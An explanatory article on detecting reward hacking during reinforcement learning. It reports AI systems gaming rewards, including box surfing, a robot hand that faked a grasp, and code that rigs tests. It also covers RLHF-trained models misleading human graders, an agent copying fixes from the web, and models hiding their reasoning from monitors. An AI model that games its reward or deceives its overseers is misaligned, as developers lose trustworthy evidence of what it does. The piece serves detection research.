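How long review takes depends on what is being reviewed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), paid reviewers took 3 to 5 seconds to compare two clips, each one to two seconds long. At that speed, 300 comparisons take about 20 minutes. Reviewing 300 computer programs at ten minutes each would take 50 hours.

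### Which rollouts to watch

Developers can often do better than watching a random sample of rollouts, most simply by watching the ones with the highest returns. In the boat race example, a developer could find a 400-point exploit this way by watching one video. But a random sample would work better if circling the lagoon scores 120. As long as circling is rare, the top ten of the 512 rollouts in each batch almost always score above 150, so a developer could watch those ten in every batch without seeing it.

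With pass-or-fail rewards, many rollouts tie for the highest return, so the developer can read a random sample of the passing ones. Suppose 40 percent of a model's rollouts pass, and 1 percent of all its rollouts pass by using an exploit. The exploit then appears in 2.5 percent of passing rollouts, and a random sample of 30 passing rollouts has a 53 percent chance of including it, compared with 26 percent for a random sample of 30 from all rollouts.

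When the reward jumps, it makes sense to compare rollouts from just before and just after the jump, preferably on the same tasks. If a manoeuvre appears in five of ten rollouts afterwards and none of ten beforehand, all five would fall in the later group by chance less than 2 percent of the time. A reviewer who compares dozens of features will still find some differences by chance. A real difference may also have nothing to do with the reward, but the reward at each step can show whether the manoeuvre earned the extra points. Comparing early and late answers also helped Wang and colleagues' log-reading agent identify planted habits. Without a jump, the developer has to choose the two periods some other way.

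A third approach is to have software group rollouts by behaviour, for instance by the places a boat visits or the commands a coding agent uses, and then watch one rollout from each group. Suppose five of 512 rollouts contain an exploit, and the software sorts the rollouts into 20 groups, one of which contains only those five. Watching one video from each group is certain to reveal the exploit, whereas watching 20 random videos would reveal it only 18 percent of the time. The method depends on choosing features that separate the exploit from ordinary behaviour. Grouping boats by position would isolate those in the lagoon, but grouping them by average speed might not.

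Only the random sample gives a direct estimate of how common an exploit is. The other methods select for unusual rollouts, so the share of exploits among them is a poor estimate of the share in the whole run.

### Hide-and-seek with boxes and ramps

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) combines videos with statistics about the behaviour of simulated agents that researchers at OpenAI trained to play hide-and-seek. A team of hiders and a team of seekers played in an arena with boxes and ramps that agents could move and lock in place. Hiders earned 1 point per time step if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them. Seekers received the opposite. For the first 40 percent of each game, the seekers could not move and neither team earned reward.

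After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build forts from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to enter the forts, and 10 million games later the hiders began locking the ramps at the edge of the arena. Baker and colleagues expected the agents to develop no further strategies. But after 380 million games, the seekers began climbing from a locked ramp onto a box and riding it to the fort. The researchers called this box surfing. It worked because the simulator let agents move themselves even when they were not standing on the ground, and a box moved with the agent holding it. The hiders eventually responded by locking all the boxes before building their fort.

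The recordings also showed agents exploiting the physics in other ways. Packt Hub, summarising OpenAI's findings, reports that hiders removed ramps from the arena by abusing how the simulator handled contact, and that seekers launched themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Before the researchers added a penalty for leaving the play area, some hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly.

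The reward was a poor guide to these changes because each team's reward depended on what the other team had learned. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to defend against box surfing, probably because small teams often had too little time to lock every box. Baker and colleagues therefore tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many were locked, during the preparation phase and over the whole game. Fort building increased the movement and locking of boxes during preparation, and ramp use increased ramp movement afterwards.

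Box surfing caused only a slight rise in box movement, and the statistic did not show which way the boxes moved or that a seeker was standing on one. But without statistics, the researchers would have had far too much to watch, since saving even every thousandth game would have produced 380,000 videos by the time surfing appeared.

It is debatable whether box surfing is an exploit. Baker and colleagues list it both as one of six successful strategies and as an example of agents taking advantage of inaccuracies in the simulator. The seekers found the hiders, which was the aim of the game, but they used a movement the designers had not intended to allow.

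### A hand that only appeared to grasp

A recording is useful only if the reviewer can recognise the exploit in it. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, people compare pairs of short video clips, a reward model learns to predict which clip they prefer, and the system trains on the predicted preference. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot, trained this way, that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned instead to put its hand between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it were grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help reviewers judge depth. A second camera or a record of contact forces could also have shown that the robot wasn't holding the object.

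Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that reviewers answered at random 10 percent of the time. Random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but the illusion of depth misled reviewers in the same direction each time, so more videos from the same camera would not have corrected the error. The sampling formula fails for the same reason when reviewers consistently mistake an exploit for success.

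### Graders who accept more wrong answers

Text can mislead reviewers too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested reviewers on a model's output before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human judgements or a reward that imitates them. In one task, the model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program. The program only had to pass the two easiest tests to earn the reward, because the researchers had found that human reviewers mostly relied on a few simple tests.

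The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers about stories and ten students to judge the programs. The reviewers had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program. They did not know whether the model had produced it before or after training.

| Task and training reward | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
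| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training made reviewers approve the model's answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more accurate. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds compared with 540), so less effort does not explain the programming result. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all of a reviewer's three to five tests, whereas the original model's typically failed the first. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few examples could be fooled in the same way.

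Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems with the training. The software had cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information to answer 86 to 88 percent of the questions. The reward models did not see the stories at all, so they could reward an argument only for sounding convincing.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. When they brought back the missing-information problems but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the original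 result depended on more than the shortened stories. They did not rerun the other two settings or the human study. Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic because human reviewers often lack time to check long documents.

The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. But it doesn't cast doubt on the reviewers' measured errors, and a developer looking for exploits is interested in exactly the runs where the reward is flawed. Here the reward favoured convincing arguments over correct ones, and human reviewers accepted more wrong answers after training.

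### AI reviewers for transcripts

Because people can read only a small fraction of rollouts, developers increasingly have language models read them, as Cursor did in its June 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.8 Max. The auditing model saw the task and the full transcript but not whether the attempt had passed, so success could not influence its verdict. The audit attributed 63 percent of the successes to retrieval. It also found that Claude had copied the fix from the public web in 57 percent of all 731 attempts and had taken it from the project's history in 9 percent.

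Jain reports no human check of these verdicts. The 14-point drop in Opus's score without those sources confirms that access to the answers mattered, but not that the auditor was right about each attempt. Even a small check would help. If people read 100 randomly chosen transcripts and agreed with the auditor on 90, this would estimate the true rate of agreement to within about 6 percentage points. The frequency of cheating also depends on the prompt, since Jain saw more attempts when the instructions told the model to keep working without stopping.

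Other studies have compared AI reviewers with people or with existing labels. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents tasks with easily exploitable tests and checked several detection methods against human review. A language model was highly effective at recognising exploits in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added little. *RH-Detect* (2026) combined eleven public datasets and found that the AUROC of off-the-shelf models ranged from 0.817 to 0.962. The four strongest models did worse on two datasets of long transcripts of agents using tools, like those Cursor's auditor had to judge.

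AI reviewers are less reliable at judging an agent's intentions. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) had models classify the reasoning behind confirmed exploits by whether the agent acknowledged, hid or disguised what it was doing. GPT-5.5 agreed with a human reviewer on 87.3 percent of 150 transcripts, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.699. GPT-5.5 labelled 35.4 percent of all 491 exploits deceptive, while the human reviewer gave that label to 24 percent of the 150.

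A reviewer who reads only the finished code may miss reward hacking. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and had two AI judges read the records of 1,258 runs. In one task, the judges agreed on 41 cases of reward hacking, and in all 41 the evidence was in the sequence of the agent's actions, not in directly visible code.

Even a full transcript can become less informative during training. Rogero notes that if developers penalise models for suspicious reasoning, the models can learn to hide their reasoning while continuing to cheat.

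### AI reviewers for videos

Most tests of AI video reviewers ask whether a robot completed its task. The usual score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the reviewer identifies correctly, so guessing scores 50 percent. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on attempts from many laboratories and simulators. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) trained a specialised judge and compared it with general models, and *OSCAR* (2026) checked GPT-5 against human labels.

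| Test | AI reviewer | Attempts reviewed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navasardyan and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash, the best of 13 | 2,197 from 14 sources | 77% |
| Chen | GPT-6 Astra | 268 by one type of robot arm | 93.3% |
| Chen | RoboJev-27B | The same 268 | 95.2% |
| Chen | RoboJev-27B | 459 from unfamiliar settings | 78.2% |
| *OSCAR* | GPT-5 | 100 by real robots | 78% |

The specialised judge scored 17 points lower when the robots, laboratories or cameras were unfamiliar, and was no better in those cases than the model it was built from. Testing an AI reviewer on one robot can therefore make it look more reliable than it will be on a new task.

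Accuracy also depends on what the reviewer has to see. Navasardyan and colleagues found that models did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but little better than chance when it depended on physical contact. On contact-heavy assembly tasks, no model exceeded 60 percent. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to assume success, and more reasoning did not correct this. The simulated hand involved both physical contact and ambiguous evidence, so an AI reviewer watching through the same camera would probably have been fooled as well. Cropping the video to the area that decided the outcome improved the best model by about 2 points.

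*RoboReward* (2026) shows a model awarding 5 out of 5 to a robot that failed to open a drawer. But not every model is biased towards reporting success. In the *OSCAR* test, GPT-5 accepted only 5 of 50 failures and rejected 17 of 50 successes. Developers can also adjust the balance between the two kinds of error. *VLAW* (2026) counted an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which greatly reduced false successes in a check of 40 hand-labelled attempts.

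Some videos don't show enough for anyone to tell whether the robot succeeded. The human reviewer couldn't decide for 65 of the 200 clips that Chen collected from public robot datasets. Chen left these out of the accuracy figures, so the models' 93 or 94 percent applies only to clips the reviewer could judge.

Training can also make videos harder to judge. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) had an AI judge videos produced by a language model's programs. People agreed with all of the AI's verdicts on the original model, but with only 88.7 percent of them after reinforcement learning. The researchers saw no clear sign of reward hacking, and they attributed the perfect initial agreement to the original model's obvious failures. An AI reviewer that does well early in a run may therefore become less accurate as the failures become subtler.

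None of these video tests measured how well a model detects exploits. If a model were shown a video of box surfing and asked whether the seekers had found the hiders, it could correctly answer yes without detecting the exploit. To detect it, the model would have to assess how the seekers found them, and it would need information about which movements the designers meant to allow.

Even an unreliable AI reviewer can help people choose which rollouts to watch. Suppose it flags 90 percent of exploits and 10 percent of honest rollouts, and 1 percent of 10,000 rollouts contain an exploit. It then flags 90 exploits and 990 honest rollouts. Most of these flags are false, but exploits make up 8 percent of the flagged rollouts. A person who watches 30 of them has a 93 percent chance of seeing at least one exploit, compared with 26 percent for 30 rollouts chosen at random. But if the AI never flags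 a particular kind of exploit, people will find it only by watching some unflagged rollouts too.

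## Repeated training runs: how often and when an exploit appears

A developer who finds an exploit in one run still doesn't know whether another seed would have found it, or how soon. In Q\*bert, only one run in three found the bug. To measure these differences, Deng and colleagues trained language models on the same pool of programming problems 325 times. The runs took about 9,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips and produced more than 19 million rollouts.

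They used two sizes of the model Qwen3, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and 33 training recipes. A recipe specifies the starting model, the order of the problems and settings such as the learning rate (the size of each update) and the number of rollouts per problem. By default, each step used 16 problems with 16 rollouts each. The problems had one of two loopholes:

- **Replacing the tests (305 runs).** The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests will check the program. If the model writes its own function with that name, the grader also accepts a program that passes this version.
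- **Passing only the examples (20 runs).** The prompt asks for minimal code that passes the examples shown, and the grader accepts any program that does. The model can simply store the example answers.

The reward was the same in both cases:

reward = 0.5 × (1 if the program compiles) + 3 × (1 if it passes the full tests or the weaker check)

Onset here is the step at which prevalence reaches 50 percent. If a run never reaches that level, Deng and colleagues record its final step as the onset, so their figures do not distinguish runs that reach it very late from runs that never do.

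### What the reward curves would have shown

A correct program and a successful exploit both earn the maximum of 3.5 points, so exploits could not have raised the score above what correct programs can earn. Without exploit labels, a developer could only have looked for an unusual rise in the score.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) studies the test-replacing loophole with the same 4-billion-parameter model. It puts the model's honest solve rate at about 35 percent when the exploit breaks out. If every program compiles, the average reward is then 0.5 + 3 × 0.35, or 1.55. It reaches about 2.5 when half of the rollouts exploit the loophole successfully, and 3.5 when all do.

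Such a large rise would be easy to see, even though each step covers only 16 problems of varying difficulty. If the pass rates of individual problems have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, the choice of problems moves the average reward by about 0.27 points from step to step. The exploit adds twice that amount once it appears in 27 percent of rollouts, so the rise would probably be visible in the reward curve before the official onset.

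Reading a few passing programs would then show whether the rise came from a loophole. At 27 percent prevalence, about half of the passing programs are exploits, so a random sample of five would include at least one exploit 97 percent of the time.

The reward and the labelled exploit rate do not always rise together. Deng and colleagues label a program as an exploit if it solves the problem but also contains a rigged test function, even though the rigged function does not increase its reward. With the other loophole, a partly correct program that passes the examples gets full reward, but they count it as an exploit only if it fails every other test. The reward can therefore rise because of this loophole while the labelled exploit rate stays flat.

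### How much the onset varies between seeds

Deng and colleagues trained the larger model ten times with each of eight recipes. They split each set of ten runs at random into two groups of five, used the median onset of one group to estimate that of the other, and repeated this 100 times. The error averaged 23.5 percent, ranging from 0 to 44.5 percent depending on the recipe.

The zero comes from a recipe with less than half the usual learning rate. Almost certainly, none of its ten runs reached onset, so all ten were assigned the same final step. Without that recipe, the average error is 27 percent.

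Onset varies more across single runs than across medians of five runs. If onsets follow a bell curve, an error of 27 percent implies that the standard deviation across single runs is roughly 40 percent of the median. With a median onset at step 100, about a third of runs would reach onset before step 60 or after step 140, and the earliest onset in ten runs would typically be near step 40. A developer who has seen an exploit appear at step 100 in one run can't assume that the next run is safe until step 100.

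This variation also limits what we can learn about different exploits from single runs. Wang and colleagues made one main run for each planted habit. If their runs vary as much between seeds, the difference between onsets at steps 91 and 116 could easily be due to chance, though the difference between steps 68 and 478 is unlikely to be.

### Simulating a run before training

Deng and colleagues also built a simulator, SimHack, to predict the onset for a recipe before anyone trains a model with it. SimHack does not model the neural network. For every programming problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct program, an exploit and any other result. A simulated run has five steps:

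1. Sample many programs from the untrained model to estimate the starting probabilities for each problem.
2. Take the next problems in the recipe's order and draw the required number of rollouts at random from the current probabilities.
3. Compare each rollout's reward with the others for the same problem, as GRPO does.
4. Use these comparisons to adjust the probabilities for every problem, including those not in the batch. Fitted parameters determine how much an exploit on one problem encourages exploits on another.
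5. Scale the adjustment to the recipe's learning rate, smooth it with earlier adjustments, and return to step 2.

Because the draws are random, 100 simulated runs give a range of onsets. The researchers fitted the parameters to ten real runs of the smaller model with a single recipe, then predicted the onsets for the larger model with all eight recipes. The average error was 11.3 percent, less than half the error of estimates from five real runs. SimHack also ranked the recipes more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the five real runs.

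SimHack's lower error does not show that simulated runs are better evidence than real ones, because the design of the comparison favours the simulator. When ten runs are split into two groups of five, the two groups' medians always fall on opposite sides of the median of all ten. A forecast exactly equal to the ten-run median would have about half the error of the five-run estimate, or around 12 percent. SimHack did about as well, which is impressive for a program that had no data from the larger model's training.

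The simulator takes much less compute than real training. The ten small runs took about 133 chip-hours, while five real runs of the larger model for each of eight recipes would take nearly 2,000. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four problem orders that they had designed to delay the exploit. In real training, the exploit appeared 96.6 percent later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones. One of the ordinary orders put the most exploit-prone problems first, so the delay relative to a random order may be smaller.

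SimHack needs runs in which somebody has already labelled the exploits. It can forecast when a known exploit will spread, but not whether a model will discover an unknown one.

### Starting rate, payoff and difficulty

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, suggest why a higher starting rate does not always mean an earlier onset, as Deng and colleagues found. They trained a small model on mathematics problems with an AI judge as the only source of reward. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". The researchers first fine-tuned the model to give such answers occasionally, then multiplied two rates to get what they call exposure:

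exposure = answers per step × share of answers of that type × share of those that the judge accepts

With 256 answers per step, a type that makes up 4 percent of answers and fools the judge half the time has an exposure of 5.1 rewarded answers per step. In all 12 of the main runs where an exploit spread, the type with the highest exposure spread first. The onset step had a rank correlation of −0.84 with exposure but only −0.51 with the starting share. A common exploit that rarely earns reward can therefore spread later than a less common one that usually does. This may partly explain the result of Deng and colleagues, whose exploit labels include some failed attempts.

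Onset was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so an exploit with a tenth of the exposure took about ten times as long to appear. Under the GRPO growth law of Rad and colleagues, an exploit that starts out a tenth as common takes only about three times as long. That law assumes that successes are rare within a group, which gives each one extra weight. Here, the judges already accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems, so a rare exploit got little extra weight. Growth then resembles plain gradient ascent, where the delay is inversely proportional to the exploit's starting share.

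The length of a run therefore affects whether an exploit seems to appear. The exploits that spread first had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before onset. An exploit that earns 5 rewards per step reaches 500 in 100 steps, but one that earns 1 per step takes 500 steps, and Lyu and colleagues stopped after 300. No exploit with an exposure below 1.92 spread first in their main runs.

With planted answers, exploits also spread more often on hard problems (12 of 21 runs) than on easy ones (none of 12). When most honest answers succeed, an exploit scores little above its group's average, so training barely reinforces it.

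Wong and colleagues found a similar pattern with the test-replacing loophole. In an early version of their environment, every observed run without countermeasures began exploiting the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps, although the untrained model had attempted it in only 0.09 percent of its programs. In the later version, all ten runs without countermeasures exploited the loophole on hard problems, compared with six of ten on an easier set. A difference that large would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time. The evidence for a difference in timing is stronger. Exploits appeared about 70 steps later on the easier problems. Extending the easier runs from 400 to 800 steps changed little, which suggests that the other four did not just need more time.

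But when Deng and colleagues presented easy problems first, exploits took over earlier than with many other orders. This may be because the hard problems then came together at the end, where few correct programs competed with exploits.

Increasing the number of rollouts per problem also made the exploit appear earlier. If an exploit appears in 0.1 percent of rollouts, a step with 16 rollouts for each of 16 problems has a 23 percent chance of containing at least one example. With 64 rollouts per problem, the chance is 64 percent. But each step then uses four times as many rollouts, so an exploit that takes over in half as many steps has needed twice as many rollouts.

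### Runs in which the exploit fails to last

Some models do not learn to use an exploit even after training on descriptions of it. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four models on about 70,000 invented documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on tasks where those methods worked, using two seeds per model. Both Olmo models learned to cheat with both seeds, but neither GPT-OSS model did with either seed. When the prompt also described the methods, all four models learned to use them.

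Two training runs in which a model doesn't learn the exploit are weak evidence that it is safe. If the model had a 75 percent chance of learning the exploit in any run, it would still not learn it in either run 6 percent of the time.

A model can also learn an exploit and then lose it. This happened in one run by Golechha and colleagues, and possibly in a study of the word game Wordle, in which a player has six turns to guess a secret word. After each guess, green tiles mark letters in the right place and yellow tiles mark letters that belong elsewhere. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes rewarding a small language model for coloured tiles in the hope that it would collect them instead of solving the puzzle quickly. Seven attempts failed to produce a lasting exploit.

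In the early attempts, the reward was an average over guesses, and collecting tiles earned only about 0.03 to 0.04 points more than solving the puzzle. The model often became better at Wordle instead. With one of these rewards, it solved 68 percent of its games, up from 57.5 percent. A later reward gave more points for yellow tiles than for green ones and added up the points over the whole game, so a long game could earn about 1.2 points more than a quick solution.

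In this sixth attempt, the average game lengthened to 5.4 and then 6 turns between groups 60 and 80 (a group was eight games with the same secret word). The reward rose to 2.75. By group 100, the average game had fallen to 3.75 turns and the reward to 1.73, and the final model showed no exploit. Someone who tested only the final model would have missed the episode. It may not have been an exploit, though, because an unusually hard secret word could also have lengthened all eight games in a group. The seventh attempt removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model and also produced no exploit.

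These failures do not show that the exploit could not be learned. The sixth attempt lasted only 800 games, about as many rollouts as Deng and colleagues used in three training steps. Each of the seven attempts used different settings and only one seed, so they do not provide a failure rate for any one group of settings.

### The chance that at least one run finds an exploit

The formula for spotting an exploit in a random sample of rollouts also applies to independent runs. If each of *K* runs has a probability *q* of finding an exploit before it ends, then:

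chance that at least one run finds the exploit = 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*K*</sup>

| Chance per run, *q* | 10 runs | 50 runs | 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | almost 100% |

With *q* at 2 percent, an exploit will probably not appear in ten runs but is almost certain to appear at least once in 200. On average, 50 runs would include one exploiting run, and 200 would include four. More runs also create more opportunities for false alarms.

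Small experiments can't rule out a *q* of 2 percent. If ten runs contain no exploit, *q* could still be as high as 26 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 2 percent takes about 150 runs without an exploit. Most of the experiments described so far used ten seeds or fewer per setting.

The formula also assumes that *q* is the same for every run. Suppose a developer doesn't know whether a task has a loophole, and *q* is 4 percent if it does and zero if it doesn't. If the two cases are equally likely, *q* averages 2 percent. Using that average in the formula gives a 98 percent chance of seeing an exploit in 200 runs of the task, but the actual chance is only 50 percent. Repeating a task can reveal a rare exploit only if the task has a loophole, so varying the tasks gives more chances of including one that does.

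### Keeping the best-scoring run

Developers who train several copies of a system often keep the one with the highest score. That copy is therefore much more likely to use an exploit than a copy from a typical run.

Suppose a developer trains 50 boat-racing agents and keeps the one with the highest score. Agents without the exploit average around 100, with a standard deviation of 5 between runs, and the exploit adds 20 points. If each run has a 2 percent chance of finding the exploit, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one does. The best agent without the exploit will probably score about 111, so an agent that uses it and scores near 120 usually ranks first. The developer therefore has about a 60 percent chance of keeping an agent that uses the exploit, even though only 2 percent of agents do. If the exploit added only 5 points, that chance would still be more than 10 percent.

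Some training methods make this selection repeatedly. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) describes a method in which many networks train in parallel with different settings, and a poor performer can copy the weights of the best network, then continue training with slightly altered settings. The copying step is called "exploit", which here means only making use of a good result. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) criticises the process as greedy because it favours networks that score well now over those that would do better later.

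If agents copy one another based on training reward, one run's exploit can spread to the whole population. Suppose one of 50 agents finds the lagoon, and at regular intervals the ten lowest-scoring agents copy the highest-scoring one. After one round 11 agents are exploiting, and after five rounds all 50 are. The runs are no longer independent, so the formula for *K* runs does not apply. The developer also loses the runs without the exploit, which would have made the exploiting run stand out.

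Choosing by a held-out measure avoids rewarding the exploit if the measure does not share the flaw. But the highest of many noisy scores is likely to be partly luck, an effect called the winner's curse. The Wordle author encountered this effect while trying to build an exploiting model by training it to imitate a scripted player. One model passed the test for an exploit because its tile reward had risen while its true score had apparently fallen by 0.051. Two more runs of the same recipe changed the true score by −0.002 and +0.002, and the author withdrew the result.

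## Statistics: false alarms when many runs are watched at once

The largest of many sudden rises in reward is partly luck, just as the best of many scores is. A developer with a hundred runs has no time to study every curve, so software has to pick out the ones to examine. An alarm that works well on one run can produce many false alarms on a hundred, although the extra runs also allow comparisons that a single run doesn't.

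### Building an alarm

A simple jump alarm compares each new value of the unsmoothed average reward with a stretch of earlier values, called the baseline window:

1. Find the median of the baseline values.
2. Find how far each baseline value lies from that median, take the median of these distances and multiply it by 1.4826. The result, called the spread here, estimates the standard deviation if the noise is normal (bell-shaped).
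3. Subtract the baseline median from each new value and divide by the spread.
4. Raise an alarm if the result is above 3.1, which happens about once in 1,000 checks with normal noise.

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, recommend measures of this kind because a few extreme values hardly affect them. Take ten invented average returns from the boat race: 100, 101, 99, 100, 102, 98, 101, 100, 99 and 107. Their median is 100 and their spread is 1.48, so the alarm goes off above 104.6. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, 100.7 and 2.5, the one lucky batch of 107 would raise the threshold to 108.4 and make the alarm much less sensitive.

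Walter Shewhart introduced alarms based on the latest value alone for factory quality control, according to Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*. They add that such alarms can be very slow to detect small changes. E. S. Page's cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, published in 1954, accumulates evidence over several values instead. In the version in the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, each new value updates a running total:

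new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + distance above the baseline in spreads − *k*)

The constant *k* is usually half the shift the user wants to detect. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) describes 0.5 as a common default. This value suits a shift of one standard deviation. If the alarm goes off when the total passes 5, normal noise triggers it about once in 940 checks, nearly as rarely as the jump alarm.

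In the next nine values of the invented series, the average return rises by about 2 points at step 13 and then jumps at step 19:

| Step | Average return | Distance above baseline, in spreads | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 101 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 12 | 99 | −0.67 | 0 |
| 13 | 102 | 1.35 | 0.85 |
| 14 | 103 | 2.02 | 2.37 |
| 15 | 101 | 0.67 | 2.55 |
| 16 | 102 | 1.35 | 3.40 |
| 17 | 103 | 2.02 | 4.92 |
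| 18 | 102 | 1.35 | 5.77 (alarm) |
| 19 | 106 | 4.05 (alarm) | 9.32 |

The CUSUM detects the small rise at step 18, although no value up to then comes near the jump threshold. The jump alarm does not go off until step 19.

An alarm used in practice needs a baseline of more than ten values, because the spread estimated from ten is typically wrong by about a third. If the estimate is a third too small, the threshold is really at 2.1 standard deviations, and normal noise exceeds it in about 2 percent of checks instead of 0.1 percent.

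### From one run to a hundred

Even with a perfect baseline, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per check adds up. If each run has 100 independent checks, then:

chance of at least one false alarm in *K* runs = 1 − 0.999<sup>100*K*</sup>

The probability of at least one false alarm is 9.5 percent for one run, 63 percent for ten and over 99.9 percent for a hundred. With a hundred runs, the developer should expect ten false alarms on average.

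A small increase in the threshold prevents most false alarms. If the noise is normally distributed, raising the threshold from 3.1 to 4.8 standard deviations cuts the false alarm rate per check from one in a thousand to one in a million. The chance of any false alarm across all 10,000 checks is then about 1 percent.

Large jumps remain easy to detect. In the boat race example, the average of 512 rollouts had a random error of about 1.3 points, so the threshold rises from 4.0 to 6.2 points. An exploit worth 20 points passes the lower threshold when it reaches 20 percent of rollouts and the higher one when it reaches 31 percent. On the S-curve with *s* = 0.1, the higher threshold delays detection by only six steps.

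The jump alarm takes longer to detect small exploits. An exploit worth 2 points raises the average by about 1.5 standard deviations once every rollout uses it. That isn't enough to trigger the alarm by itself, so the alarm goes off only when random variation also pushes a batch's average over the threshold. This takes about 17 checks on average at the lower threshold and about 1,500 at the higher one, which is longer than many training runs.

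A CUSUM copes much better with the stricter standard. Halme and Koivunen give an approximate lower limit on the average delay of any alarm that has to be this reliable:

shortest average delay = ln(average number of checks between false alarms) / *I*

For a shift in normal noise, *I* is half the square of the shift in standard deviations, or about 1.18 for the 2-point exploit. The limit on the delay is therefore about 6 checks with one false alarm per thousand checks and 12 with one per million, and a suitably set CUSUM comes close to both. Watching ten times as many runs without raising the total number of false alarms requires a false-alarm rate ten times lower in each run. This adds only about two checks to the delay, because the limit depends on the logarithm of that rate.

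### Three ways to correct for many tests

The most cautious correction limits the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of even one false alarm. The Bonferroni method does this by dividing the acceptable chance by the number of checks. For a 5 percent chance over 10,000 checks, each check can have a false-alarm rate of only 0.0005 percent, which puts the threshold at 4.4 standard deviations. The method works even if the checks are not independent.

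Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that this is often stricter than necessary. In a search for promising drugs, for example, a few false leads do little harm as long as they don't overwhelm the follow-up work. A developer who reads rollouts after each alarm is in a similar position. Benjamini and Hochberg proposed limiting the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false findings among all findings (counted as zero when there are none). Their method uses p-values, each of which is the chance that noise alone would produce a result at least as extreme:

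1. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest rank *i* for which the p-value is at most *i* × *q*/*m*, where *q* is the acceptable false discovery rate.
3. Accept that result and all those with smaller p-values.

They applied it to a trial that compared two heart-attack treatments in 15 ways. With a limit of 5 percent, the Bonferroni correction counts a difference as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.0033, and three differences qualified. The new method also counted a fourth, a reduction in deaths, because its p-value of 0.0095 was below the limit for rank four, 4 × 0.05/15 = 0.0133.

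This method helps most when there are many real effects. If 2 of 100 runs contain an exploit, the method may double the p-value cutoff for the second, from 0.0005 to 0.001, but that lowers the threshold only from 3.3 to 3.1 standard deviations. If no run contains an exploit, every alarm is false, and the method must be as strict as a family-wise correction.

Both methods assume a fixed set of tests, but a developer watches continuously and may stop whenever something looks wrong. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that if an alarm's average waiting time in clean runs is finite, a developer who waits for the first alarm will eventually get one even if no run contains an exploit. Every alarm at that moment will then be false. Making the average wait longer while keeping it finite doesn't change this.

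Dandapanthula and Ramdas therefore divide the error rate by the expected monitoring time and limit that ratio. For a 5 percent false discovery rate over at most 500 steps, the ratio must stay below 0.05/500, or 0.0001. The guarantee holds for any stopping rule with an expected duration of 500 steps or less, including one that depends on what the developer sees in the other runs.

Training runs usually have a planned length, which makes the problem easier. A developer who knows that 100 runs will have 100 checks each can apply a Bonferroni correction to all 10,000 checks and stop at any time. The sequential methods are more useful when the number of runs or their length isn't fixed in advance.

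### When the noise is not so well behaved

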